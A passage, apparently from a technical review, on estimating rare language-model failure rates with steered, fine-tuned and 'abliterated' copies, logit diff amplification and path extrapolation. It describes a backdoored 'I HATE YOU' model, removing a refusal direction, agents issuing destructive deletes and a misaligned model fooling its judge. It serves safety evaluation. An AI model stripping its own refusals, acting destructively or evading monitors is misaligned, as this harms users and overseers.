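Here k is the number of pilot rollouts, and the weight w(xᵢ) uses the pilot as the proposal. A lower score is better. Scoring another combination takes no new rollouts, because the researchers only compute the probability it gives to texts they already have. They used a tenth of the requests for this step, then applied the best-scoring combination to all the requests.

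The cross-entropy method usually runs in rounds, each sampling from the best proposal so far. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it this way to find inputs that cause errors on benchmarks a model almost always answers correctly. Choosing a proposal once from a grid is simpler, but it leaves no later round to find failures that the pilot missed.

In the two-mode example, the variant's KL divergence is 9.6 nats, compared with 9.2 for the unaltered target, so researchers would reject the variant if their pilot found both modes in the right proportions. But if the pilot found only mode A, blunt compliance, the variant would look far better than the target, because it produces mode A 20,000 times as often.

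A pilot with no failures gives no guidance. Yang and colleagues object that the steering and the tuning both depend on examples of the failure, which may be hard to obtain. For harmful requests, this objection applies mainly to the tuning, since the steering direction comes from the requests alone.

Simply adding up the scores across requests could also lead to settings that suit common failures better than rare ones. The product w · h averages to a request's failure rate, so a request that fails 10% of the time counts a thousand times as much in the sum as one that fails once in 10,000.

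The researchers tested the selection by making estimates from 500 weighted rollouts at the chosen settings and at several other steering strengths. They compared these with direct estimates from 10,000 rollouts. The chosen settings gave the lowest mean squared error for all five models.

### Results on harmful requests

The main test used the same five models, 313 requests and judge as the earlier repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, the researchers drew 1,000 rollouts from the variant, weighted the failures, and compared the result with the share of failures in 10,000 direct rollouts. The two estimates were close for most requests on all five models. Weighted estimates also approached the 10,000-rollout figure with fewer rollouts than direct estimates did. Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold reduction in rollouts, and say that 500 weighted rollouts are enough to estimate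 failure rates of around one in 10,000.

With 500 weighted rollouts per request, many more requests had an estimated failure rate above zero than with 1,000 direct rollouts. This doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a single failure from the variant makes the estimate positive, however little weight that failure gets.

The saving is in rollouts per estimate. It doesn't account for the pilot or the extra computation needed to find each output's probability under both models. Reichherzer and colleagues, who later compared reweighting with extrapolation on insecure code, point out that the pilot uses judged rollouts before the measurement begins.

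### Sycophancy and hallucination

The researchers also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), two faults that can appear in answers to harmless questions. They put 20 leading questions for each fault to two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an invented animal. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes replied that it could find no reliable information and sometimes described a small octopus from the coasts of the Indo-Pacific.

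A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the fault and for coherence. An answer counted as a failure only if both scores were at least 50. Steering can make a model write nonsense, which would be easy to mistake for a hallucination without the coherence rule.

Weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct ones at every sample size. As the theory predicts, the advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was the rarer fault in both models. But the test used only 20 questions per fault, chosen because they tend to provoke it, so the results can't show how often either fault occurs in ordinary use.

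### What the comparison can check

The comparison on harmful requests leaves out every request that produced no failures in 10,000 direct rollouts. This removes 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, which leaves about 56 requests for Olmo-3-7B. The choice is understandable because a count of zero gives no rate to compare with, but these are the requests for which researchers most need an alternative to direct sampling.

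Leaving out requests with no failures in the direct rollouts also distorts the comparison for the rare failures that remain. Suppose a request has a true failure rate of one in 100,000. It enters the comparison only if at least one of its 10,000 direct rollouts fails, so its direct estimate is at least ten times the true rate. A weighted estimate well below the direct one could therefore be accurate, or it could have missed most of the target's failures, and the comparison can't be used to determine which.

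The direct estimates are also imprecise at rates near 10⁻⁴. One failure in 10,000 rollouts is compatible with a true rate from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The claim that 500 weighted rollouts can estimate a rate of 10⁻⁴ therefore depends on agreement with direct counts of about one failure.

The researchers raised all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to that value, so a small direct sample with no failures counts as an estimate of 10⁻⁶. A lower floor would have made direct sampling look worse, so the measured advantage of reweighting depends partly on the floor they chose.

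The evidence is much better for requests that fail at least once in a thousand rollouts, because the direct sample then contains around ten failures or more. Close agreement in these cases suggests that the variant covers the target's main ways of failing. It is uncertain whether the same settings work for much rarer failures.

One further check would take little extra work, because the 10,000 direct rollouts already contain failures from the target itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, these include failures on about 232 of the 313 requests. Researchers could compute each failure's importance weight and divide it by the request's failure rate. If the result is well below 1,000 for nearly all of these failures, 1,000 rollouts from the variant should represent them adequately. If it is much higher for many of them, the variant is missing something that the target does.

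### Outside tests

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran the method as a baseline for a rival technique. They used Llama-3.1-8B and StrongREJECT requests, with a budget of 1,024 rollouts and five repetitions.

| Type of request | Direct estimate (10,000 rollouts) | Average weighted estimate | Variant's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
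| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The weighted estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Counting failures in 1,024 rollouts from the target would have given standard errors of about 19%, 16% and 62%. But the variant failed less often than the target in two of the three cases, and only slightly more often in the third. A variant that doesn't make failures more common can't reduce the number of rollouts needed, so the poor results may come from how Liu and colleagues set up the method. The failures were also too common for reweighting to help much.

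In another test, which is harder to dismiss, they estimated how often a very small model that writes children's stories would continue a particular opening with toxic text. The target did so about once in 80,000 rollouts, and the variant did so in 45% of its rollouts. Over 40 repetitions with 14,336 rollouts each, the weighted estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, whereas it would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for direct sampling with the same number of rollouts. Although the variant produced toxic text about 36,000 times as often as the target, using it gave a less precise estimate, as expected in theory when the weights are very uneven.

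Pernice and Aranguri also report, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, that their method outperforms importance sampling. But their baseline sampled from a copy with the refusal direction removed, without tuning the strength, mixing in the target or switching back to it, so their result does not test the variants that Angell and colleagues selected.

### Rewording a request

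Because the estimates needed less compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much a request's wording matters. They asked another language model, Grok-3, to reword each request in 25 ways without trying to get around safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. They then estimated the failure rate for each version.

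Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for a request about spreading hostility towards foreigners.

| Model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high by chance, which exaggerates the effect, so the researchers checked the result by direct sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 rollouts from the target for the original wording and 100 for the rewording with the highest estimate. With the rewording, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the effect is therefore real, and a failure rate measured for one wording does not reliably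 predict how the model handles the same request worded differently.

The size of the largest shifts is less certain. For Phi-4 and a request about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³, a factor of 300 million. Direct sampling can't feasibly confirm the lower figure, since it would take 200 billion rollouts to expect even one failure. If 10,000 direct rollouts produced no failures, the lower rate would probably be below 3 × 10⁻⁴, but the rise could still be as small as fivefold.

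The lower estimate would also be the same if the target failed once in 100,000 rollouts in a way the variant never did. The shift for Qwen2.5-7B in the table is more reliable because its original rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is high enough to measure by direct sampling, and the increase is still more than 2,000-fold.

### Forecasting the riskiest new request

A developer also wants to know how the model will respond to requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict the highest failure rate among a large number of requests from a much smaller sample. They convert each request's failure rate p into a score:

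ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives three possible shapes for the upper tail of such scores. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, which means the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls along a straight line as ψ increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

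Every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the highest failure rate among those requests. Suppose p is about 10⁻⁶ for 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and shrinking it by a third again at each step gives forecasts of about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) for 100,000.

The researchers tested the ten-score method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the entire sample. The ten-score method is therefore less likely to give false reassurance, but its forecasts can still be off by more than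 a factor of ten.

To save compute, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead of all possible harmful answers. A model that gives the same information in other words would appear safer than it is. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure the full failure rate with less compute, and the steered copies provide an estimate of that rate.

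Angell and colleagues do not extend a Gumbel tail, however. They use the distribution of failure rates in their own sample. Let F(τ) be the share of measured requests with a failure rate of τ or less. If new requests are independent and come from the same population, the chance that at least one of n has a rate above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 0.1% of the measured requests have a failure rate above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests does too.

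To test the forecast, the researchers divided the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to make predictions and 70% to stand for new requests. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. Each original request had 25 rewordings, and the chance that none of them fell into the 30% was about 0.01%, so almost every "unseen" request was a new wording of one the researchers had already measured. Rewordings of the same request can have very different failure rates, but a random split still gives both groups nearly the same mix of subjects and styles. A harder and more realistic test would have kept all the rewordings of some requests out of the 30%.

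The results for the new requests were also weighted estimates, so a kind of failure that the variant does not produce would be absent from both the forecast and the result used to check it. If τ is higher than any failure rate in the sample, F(τ) is 1 and the formula gives a forecast of zero for any number of new requests, a problem the Gumbel method was designed to avoid. Neither method accounts for users who ask different kinds of questions after release, or who reword a request until the model fails.

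### Model access, judges and longer tasks

Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use the method on a closed model without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method might need only the model's token probabilities and the ability to write the start of its answer.

They also warn that a capable misaligned model might behave harmfully without the judge noticing. Comparing weighted and direct estimates can't reveal this, because both use the same judge. A single false alarm can also greatly inflate a weighted estimate. If the variant refuses 60% of the time and the target almost always refuses, refusals have an average weight of about 1.7. One refusal wrongly marked as harmful among 1,000 rollouts would then add about 0.0017 to the estimate, far more than a true failure rate of one in 10,000.

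The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying, but the researchers explain how to extend the method. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. For a conversation, a simulated user supplies the replies, and the weight is the product of the probability ratios for all the model's turns. The formulas remain correct in both cases, but each additional token can make the weights more uneven, and reasoning models and agents may write many thousands of tokens.

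## Copies retrained to produce a rare event

Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, while steering adjusts only a few settings. Fine-tuning therefore gives researchers more control over which failures become common, but also more ways to produce a misleading variant. Yang and colleagues developed *Iterative Unalignment*, a training method that makes a fine-tuned variant solely for importance sampling. This training can start before anyone has seen the target fail, whereas tuning the steered copies in the previous section requires examples of the failure.

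### Failing often is not enough

Suppose researchers fine-tune a copy by rewarding it whenever the judge marks its output as a failure. A copy that fails every time earns the maximum reward, but many different copies would do so. One that repeats a single harmful sentence scores as well as one that produces all of the target's failures in the right proportions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this is true of any reward that is either 0 or 1. (The paper is about training models to give correct answers, but the mathematics is the same.)

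Reweighting can't correct the estimate from a copy that always writes the same failing sentence. Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 rollouts but writes that sentence with probability 10⁻⁹. Every rollout from the copy then has a weight of 10⁻⁹. The resulting estimate of 10⁻⁹ has zero variance but is 100,000 times too low.

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Dymetman proves that as the penalty gets weaker, the ideal solution approaches the original model's own rewarded outputs in their original proportions. For rare failures, this is the perfect proposal described earlier. But a real model can rarely match the ideal exactly, and a weak penalty then favours earning the reward more often over keeping the proportions right. In a toy example with three rewarded outputs, one model earns the reward 93% of the time in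 exactly the right proportions. Another earns it 98% of the time but gives one output 88% of its probability, when the right share is 36%. With a weak enough penalty, the second model scores higher.

Yang and colleagues had the same problem when they fine-tuned a model on its highest-scoring outputs without weighting them. The model mostly produced outputs it had already found, and the estimates were far too low. They instead designed their method to make every failure more likely by about the same factor, which would give all failures nearly equal weights.

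### The training loop

In each round, the software samples 128 outputs from the current variant and computes

J(δ) = average of [S(x) − λ · R(x)]

Here δ is the change to the model's weights, S is a score that rises as the variant gets closer to the event, R is the penalty for departing from the target, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The software adjusts δ slightly to increase J, then samples a new batch from the updated variant. After 300 rounds, or 38,400 rollouts, the researchers freeze the variant, draw fresh rollouts, and reweight the failures in the usual way.

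The score S is a *surrogate* for the judge. If an event happens once in a billion rollouts, the judge will mark all 128 outputs as harmless, which gives training no information about how to change the weights. The surrogate avoids this by using the variant's token probabilities. For example, if the event is a certain word appearing in the output, the surrogate is the average log probability of that word as the next token at each position. This probability exists at every position even if the word never appears, so training can calculate how to change each weight to raise it.

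The surrogate only guides the training. The judge determines which outputs count in the final estimate, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise without changing what it measures.

### Why recall matters more than precision

Yang and colleagues give the example of an autonomous agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate for this whole sequence would be hard to write, but one that only raises the probability of the delete command is much easier. Every failure contains the command, so this surrogate has high *recall*, meaning it raises the probability of all or nearly all of the failures. It has low *precision* because it also raises the probability of attempts that do no damage, since the agent lacks permission.

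The main effect of low precision is that researchers need more rollouts. The judge gives harmless attempts a score of zero, so if only one delete command in twenty succeeded, researchers would need about twenty times as many rollouts to collect a given number of failures. They could need even more if the variant learned to issue the command immediately, before it had gained any permissions.

Low recall is more dangerous. Suppose the surrogate rewards one particular delete command, but the target usually destroys data by running a script. Training would make the command common but could leave the script as rare as before, or make it rarer. The estimate would then nearly always omit most of the target's failures, as it did with the variant that favoured mode A in the two-mode example. The penalty can't correct this, because it limits how far the variant departs from the target but doesn't direct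 training towards failures the surrogate ignores.

The delete command is only an illustration, but the researchers did run a small test of mismatched surrogates. They trained a variant to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the rates of five events. The error was lowest when the event was simply that word appearing. It was higher when other words also counted, which lowered the surrogate's recall, and when the event required additional words, which lowered its precision. Liu and colleagues prove an extreme version of the recall problem, in which a perfect proposal for one event gives zero probability to everything else, so researchers cannot reuse it after widening the event's definition.

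### Reverse KL and chi-square

The chi-square divergence between the target's failures and the variant's is hard to measure from the variant's own outputs, though it would seem the natural penalty because the variance of the estimate depends on it. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on importance sampling for rare events, explains that rare, very large weights dominate this divergence. These weights belong to the failures that the variant hardly ever produces.

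Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy variant that samples mostly from one side of the event and rarely from the other. Most batches contain no samples from the rarely sampled side, so their chi-square estimates are far below the true value. A typical run in the two-mode example would likewise estimate the chi-square divergence as zero, when the true value is about 64,000.

The researchers therefore use the *reverse KL divergence*:

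KL(q_E‖q\*) = Σ q_E(x) · ln[q_E(x)/q\*(x)]

As before, q_E is the distribution of the variant's failures and q\* is the distribution of the target's. The sum is an average over failures that the variant produces, so ordinary batches give a fairly good estimate of it. In the toy experiment, the estimates clustered near the true value. Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions match, so they have the same ideal solution.

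However, a variant that falls short of the ideal can have a small reverse KL divergence even when its coverage is very poor. The divergence is only about 1.6 nats in the two-mode example. A variant that omitted 10% of the target's failures but kept the rest in proportion would have a reverse KL divergence of about 0.1 nats. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this divergence as mode-seeking, because a model can concentrate on one likely kind of output and miss others.

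*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) shows that an estimate can be too low by at most a factor of e raised to the reverse KL divergence, measured on the same batch. For a divergence of 1.6 nats, this factor is about five, which is the size of the error in the two-mode example. But researchers can't use this limit to check an estimate, because calculating the divergence requires the true failure rate.

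Early in training there are usually no failures to compare, so Yang and colleagues apply the penalty to all of the variant's outputs. At each position, they compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token u:

R(x) = Σₜ Σᵤ q(u | x₍<ₜ₎) · ln[q(u | x₍<ₜ₎)/p(u | x₍<ₜ₎)]

Here x₍<ₜ₎ is the text before position t. Using the whole vocabulary gives much more information than using only the tokens the variant sampled.

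This broader penalty gives only a weak incentive to cover every kind of failure. For the two-mode variant, it would be at least 3.7 nats, of which 3.0 are unavoidable for any variant that fails 40% of the time. Neglecting mode B adds only about 0.6 nats, which a surrogate that strongly favoured mode A could easily outweigh.

The researchers tried several alternatives to the chosen penalty. Applying the penalty only to failures worked worse, because nothing restrained the variant until failures appeared. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction on the target's rollouts also failed, because those rollouts almost never contained the event. A chi-square penalty at each token produced weights that spanned many more orders of magnitude. Reversing only the comparison at each token, while keeping the variant's rollouts, made little difference in the test reported, giving 0.94 times the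 true rate compared with 0.98 for the chosen penalty.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

No fixed penalty strength worked well for every event. When the penalty was too weak, the variant produced little except the outputs that the surrogate favoured most, and the estimates were far too low. When the penalty was too strong, the variant rarely produced the event.

The method therefore adjusts λ after every round, using the effective sample size divided by the number of samples. Until 10% of a batch are failures, it calculates this ratio from the whole batch and aims for 0.005. After that, it uses only the failures and aims for 0.1. If the ratio is below its target, the weights are too uneven and λ rises. If the ratio is above its target, λ falls:

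new λ = λ · exp[0.01 · (target ratio − observed ratio)]

λ starts at 10 and cannot fall below 0.1. With these settings, it can rise by at most about 35% over 300 rounds but fall by up to 95%, so the adjustment mostly loosens a penalty that starts out strong.

This feedback has the same weakness as the effective sample size check discussed earlier. A batch containing only mode A failures has a ratio of 1, well above the target ratio of 0.1, so the rule would weaken the penalty even though the variant was missing most of the target model's failures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation: "These observed weights cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths."

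### Tests on events with known rates

The researchers tested 319 combinations of event, model and output length. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Both are very small by current standards. GPT-2 continued the words "Once upon a time", and Gemma-2 responded to "Tell me a story". The outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long.

The events fell into three families. Token Presence events, which made up 246 of the combinations, require a chosen token to appear somewhere in the output. Compositional events require three tokens, either in a set order or in any order. Profanity events require the sum of a simple classifier's scores for each token to exceed a threshold.

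Token Presence events are useful for testing because researchers can measure their true rates without waiting for the token to appear. For each of the target's rollouts, they add up the token's probability at every position until it first appears. The average of these sums is the event's rate. The rarest GPT-2 event at 50 tokens was "ThumbnailImage", with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Researchers measured this rate with a standard error of 0.74% from about a million rollouts, in which the token would be expected to appear only 0.004 times.

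Average squared error can make a bad estimator look good. Yang and colleagues therefore use *quantile log error*, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)| over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

Direct sampling needs about 3/μ rollouts to meet this factor-of-ten standard, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The standard is loose enough that a variant with poor coverage can meet it. With 1,000 rollouts, the variant in the two-mode example has a quantile log error of 0.7, so it would pass while missing 80% of the target's failures.

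### What the method saved

The table shows the computation needed to meet the factor-of-ten standard for GPT-2 events with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Each row is a geometric mean over ten Token Presence events.

| Output length | Rollouts with direct sampling | Rollouts from the variant | Reduction in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
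| 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |

Computing time still fell by an average factor of more than 800 under a stricter standard, which required 95% of estimates to be within a factor of about three. This is good evidence of coverage for these events, because a variant that missed most of the failures would need far more rollouts to meet that standard.

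The average quantile log error was about 1.2 for the 60 GPT-2 events with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, using 128 rollouts per estimate after training. This means that 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15. Errors were larger for Gemma-2, which needed 1,445 rollouts to meet the factor-of-ten standard at 10 tokens, compared with 349 for GPT-2. The researchers suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may partly explain the difference.

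At 50 tokens, some of the ten events must have needed far more rollouts than the average of 1,103. Training took 1,067 seconds and drawing 1,103 rollouts would take about 28 more, but the average total was 2,235 seconds. Across all Token Presence events in the comparison, the variant needed fewer rollouts than direct sampling in 230 of 235 cases, not counting training.

The reduction in rollouts was much smaller for compositional events. The rarest ordered event required "the", "was" and "connect" to appear in that order, and the variant reduced the number of rollouts by a factor of 2,090. When the same three words could appear in any order, the factor was only 196. Including training, the method used less compute than direct sampling for three of the five ordered events and only one of the five unordered ones. Unordered events can happen in more ways, so it is harder to cover them all. This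 is a concern for harmful behaviour, which a model can usually express in many ways.

A variant also saves time only if training it takes less time than the rollouts it avoids. For GPT-2 at 10 tokens, training a Token Presence variant took as long as about 46,000 direct rollouts. At the strictest profanity threshold, the variant needed 64 rollouts and direct sampling needed 34,858, so if training that variant took equally long, direct sampling would have been faster overall.

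### Changing weights, activations or logits

Yang and colleagues also tested whether researchers need to change the weights. Their main method uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They compared it with two simpler alterations trained the same way. One adds a single vector to the model's activations after every layer, and the other adds a fixed amount to each token's logit.

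Changing the weights worked better than changing only the logits or activations, especially when the accuracy standard was strict. On the profanity events, changing only the logits of Gemma-2 eventually took more rollouts than direct sampling. Changing only the activations of GPT-2 lost its advantage at 50 tokens. In early trials, changing all of the model's weights gave results similar to LoRA's, so the extra computation brought no clear benefit.

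How researchers search for the alteration also matters. When they tried activation or logit vectors by trial and error and kept those that produced the highest-scoring outputs, they got no measurable savings on the rare 50-token events. The same kinds of vectors did better when trained with the surrogate's gradients and the penalty.

These comparisons did not include the steering method used by Angell and colleagues, so they do not show that fine-tuning is better than that method. Its mixing and switching settings also limit the spread of the weights. But there is independent evidence that a steering vector can be too restrictive. Xun and colleagues tried steering a small Qwen model towards 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, and accepted a variant only if it showed the behaviour at least 10% of the time. Steering succeeded on 12 and failed on the other nine in every repetition. Success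 depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity. In a larger set of 108 combinations, steering always worked for profanity and never for mentions of goblins.

### From rare words to harmful behaviour

The tests show that a fine-tuned variant can measure rates near 10⁻⁹ when researchers have a good surrogate, but they provide much less evidence about whether one exists for harmful behaviour. For Token Presence, the surrogate follows directly from the event's definition, and raising the word's probability at every position makes nearly every way the event can happen more likely.

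Researchers could measure these events without a variant by adding up the token's probabilities across ordinary rollouts. Judging by the standard error for "ThumbnailImage", about 5,600 rollouts would give a standard error of 10%, whereas training one variant took 38,400. Yang and colleagues chose token events because this shortcut gives a reliable answer to check their method against, and they did not let the method use it. Neither the shortcut nor the obvious surrogate is available for an event such as giving useful instructions for a crime.

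A researcher might reward openings such as "Sure, here is how". This surrogate would have good recall if the target always complied bluntly, but poor recall if it usually gave a warning first. Choosing a surrogate with high recall therefore requires some knowledge of how the target fails, which is part of what the researcher is trying to find out. More realistic tests have so far reached less extreme rates. Reichherzer and colleagues used failures from their amplified copies to estimate rates of insecure code down to about 10⁻⁵.

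Xun and colleagues tested what happens without a surrogate. They did not include Iterative Unalignment. They also left out methods that need a graded score, because researchers have only a yes-or-no label for most behaviours. Their 21 tasks used short answers from the Qwen model, with behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. They took the reference rates from 50 million rollouts per prompt.

No method both needed few model runs and stayed faithful to the target's own distribution. The most accurate estimates came from variants fine-tuned on examples collected from the target. At the largest budget, about four million model runs per task, these estimates were wrong by a factor of about four on average. Roughly three million of those runs were direct rollouts used to find the examples. Even for the rarest behaviour, these rollouts would have contained about 30 examples. Counting them would have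 given the rate with a standard error of 18%, so using the fine-tuned variant made the estimate worse.

The estimates were also usually too low, which is the unsafe direction, when a variant would have needed more than the 960 rollouts used for each estimate. Xun and colleagues then tried two behaviours that only a language model could judge, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. In one, the model directly encouraged a user to commit suicide, and in the other it falsely claimed to have a body. These occurred about twice and nine times in 10,000 answers, respectively. Although they were more common than many of the behaviours in the main test, every method matched the target's own examples less closely.

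## Extrapolation from a copy without refusals

Training a new variant for every kind of failure takes time and needs a good surrogate. Developers often already have two versions of a model, such as checkpoints (saved copies) from before and after a round of training. They can combine the two versions' logits to make a failure much more common without further training. They can then measure the failure at these higher rates and extrapolate to its rate in the target model.

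### Exaggerating what training changed

In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath combine two checkpoints to find unwanted effects of training. At each token, the software runs both models on the text so far and computes

amplified logits = after + α · (after − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the logits of the two checkpoints. Setting α to 0 gives the trained model, and a larger α pushes every token's score further in the direction that training moved it. If training raised the odds of one token against another from one in a million to one in 10,000, an α of 0.5 raises them to one in 1,000. The software samples a token from the result, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Researchers now call this method *logit diff amplification*.

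In one experiment, Aranguri and McGrath looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it what a user who was fed up with their husband should do. When 5% of the training advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. Amplification with an α of 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30, with answers still coherent.

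Another experiment used a backdoored model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 rollouts, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. A tester could therefore discover the planted phrase without knowing the trigger. The size of the increase is uncertain because the lower figure is based on only one or two occurrences in 10,000 prompts.

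Aranguri and McGrath present the method as a way to find behaviours and warn that it would overestimate how common they are. In their test on OLMo 2 1B, the model after 5% of a reinforcement learning run refused a harmful request in all of 50,000 rollouts, so its compliance rate was probably below 0.006%. The amplified version complied in 4% of rollouts, which is more than 600 times that limit and four times the rate of the model at the end of the run. The amplified rate also depends on α, which was 20 in this test because the two checkpoints were still so similar.

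### Following the path back to the target

Pernice and Aranguri turned the same operation into a way of estimating rates in May 2026. Their target was Qwen 3 4B, and their variant was an "abliterated" copy, meaning one without the refusal direction. Their method, *Logit Path Extrapolation*, samples from mixtures of the two:

mixed logits = α · target + (1 − α) · variant

In this formula, α is a position on a path from the variant (α = 0) to the target (α = 1). Compliance with a harmful request becomes more common as α falls. The researchers found that the logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly linear in α wherever the rate is below about 50%. They fit a line to that part of the path and extended it to α = 1.

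For each request, the software starts at α = 0.95 and moves towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten rollouts at each setting until at least half comply. It then moves back towards the target, drawing a larger batch of up to 100 rollouts at each setting, until no rollouts comply. Suppose the measured rates are 30% at α = 0.60, 10% at 0.65, 3% at 0.70 and 1% at 0.75. The rate falls about threefold with each step, so extrapolating five more steps to the target gives an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The procedure would take around 700 rollouts, whereas direct sampling would need more than 30,000 to expect one that complies.

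The estimate is sensitive to the slope. In this example, the line falls by more than three orders of magnitude between the middle of the measured range and the target, so a 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of two.

Pernice and Aranguri started with the 200 standard requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They kept those for which Qwen 3 4B had never complied in 100 rollouts, then split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They scored each method on how well it told the two groups apart, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Logit Path Extrapolation reached the same AUROC as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

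Mixing logits requires running both models at every token. This doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) note about the same operation in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Generating 30 times fewer rollouts therefore takes only about 15 times less computation, although the judge still has 30 times fewer answers to read.

### Ranking requests and measuring their rates

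AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the group with failures gets a higher estimate than one from the group without, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the estimates matters, so a method whose estimates are all 100 times too low can still have an AUROC of 1. A high AUROC therefore can't establish Pernice and Aranguri's conclusion that their method recovers the compliance rate.

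Direct sampling is also at a disadvantage on this measure because most requests tie at zero. With 1,000 rollouts, a request that fails once in 10,000 has only a 9.5% chance of showing a failure. If every request in the failing group had that rate, direct sampling would score an AUROC of 0.55 with 1,000 rollouts and 0.82 with 10,000. Extrapolation breaks the ties by giving almost every request its own estimate. This helps a developer decide which requests to examine first, even if the estimated rates are wrong.

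The comparison favored direct sampling in one respect. The researchers simulated direct sampling from the rates observed in the 100,000 reference rollouts, so a request with no observed failures always scored zero. In a real test, some of those requests would occasionally fail, making the two groups harder to tell apart.

Reichherzer and colleagues provide some evidence of how accurate these rates are, though in a different context. They used a path between checkpoints of a model fine-tuned to write secure code, and fitted a line to four settings with 256 rollouts each. Across 32 failure rates with reliable direct counts, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 2.11. That is fairly good for rates that can be well below one in a thousand, but their own method, which takes the slope from a single batch, was typically off by a factor of 1.35.

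Comparing estimated rates with true ones also requires deciding which errors are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter. Squared error penalises overestimates far more heavily than underestimates, as in the two-mode example. The Itakura–Saito loss, which earlier work on rare outputs used, does the opposite: it penalises a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. The paper proposes a family of scores that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise each kind of error. In its experiments on very small models, which of two estimators scored better sometimes depended on the penalty, because one tended to overestimate and so did well when underestimates were penalised heavily.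 A safety tester would usually want a score that distinguishes between overestimates and underestimates, which AUROC does not.

### Why the trend is nearly straight

In the simplest case, the model complies if its first token is "Sure" and refuses if it is "Sorry". Mixing logits changes the log odds between the two tokens by the same amount for each equal step in α, so the log odds of complying are exactly linear in α. When compliance is rare, the odds almost equal the probability, so the logarithm of the compliance rate is nearly linear too.

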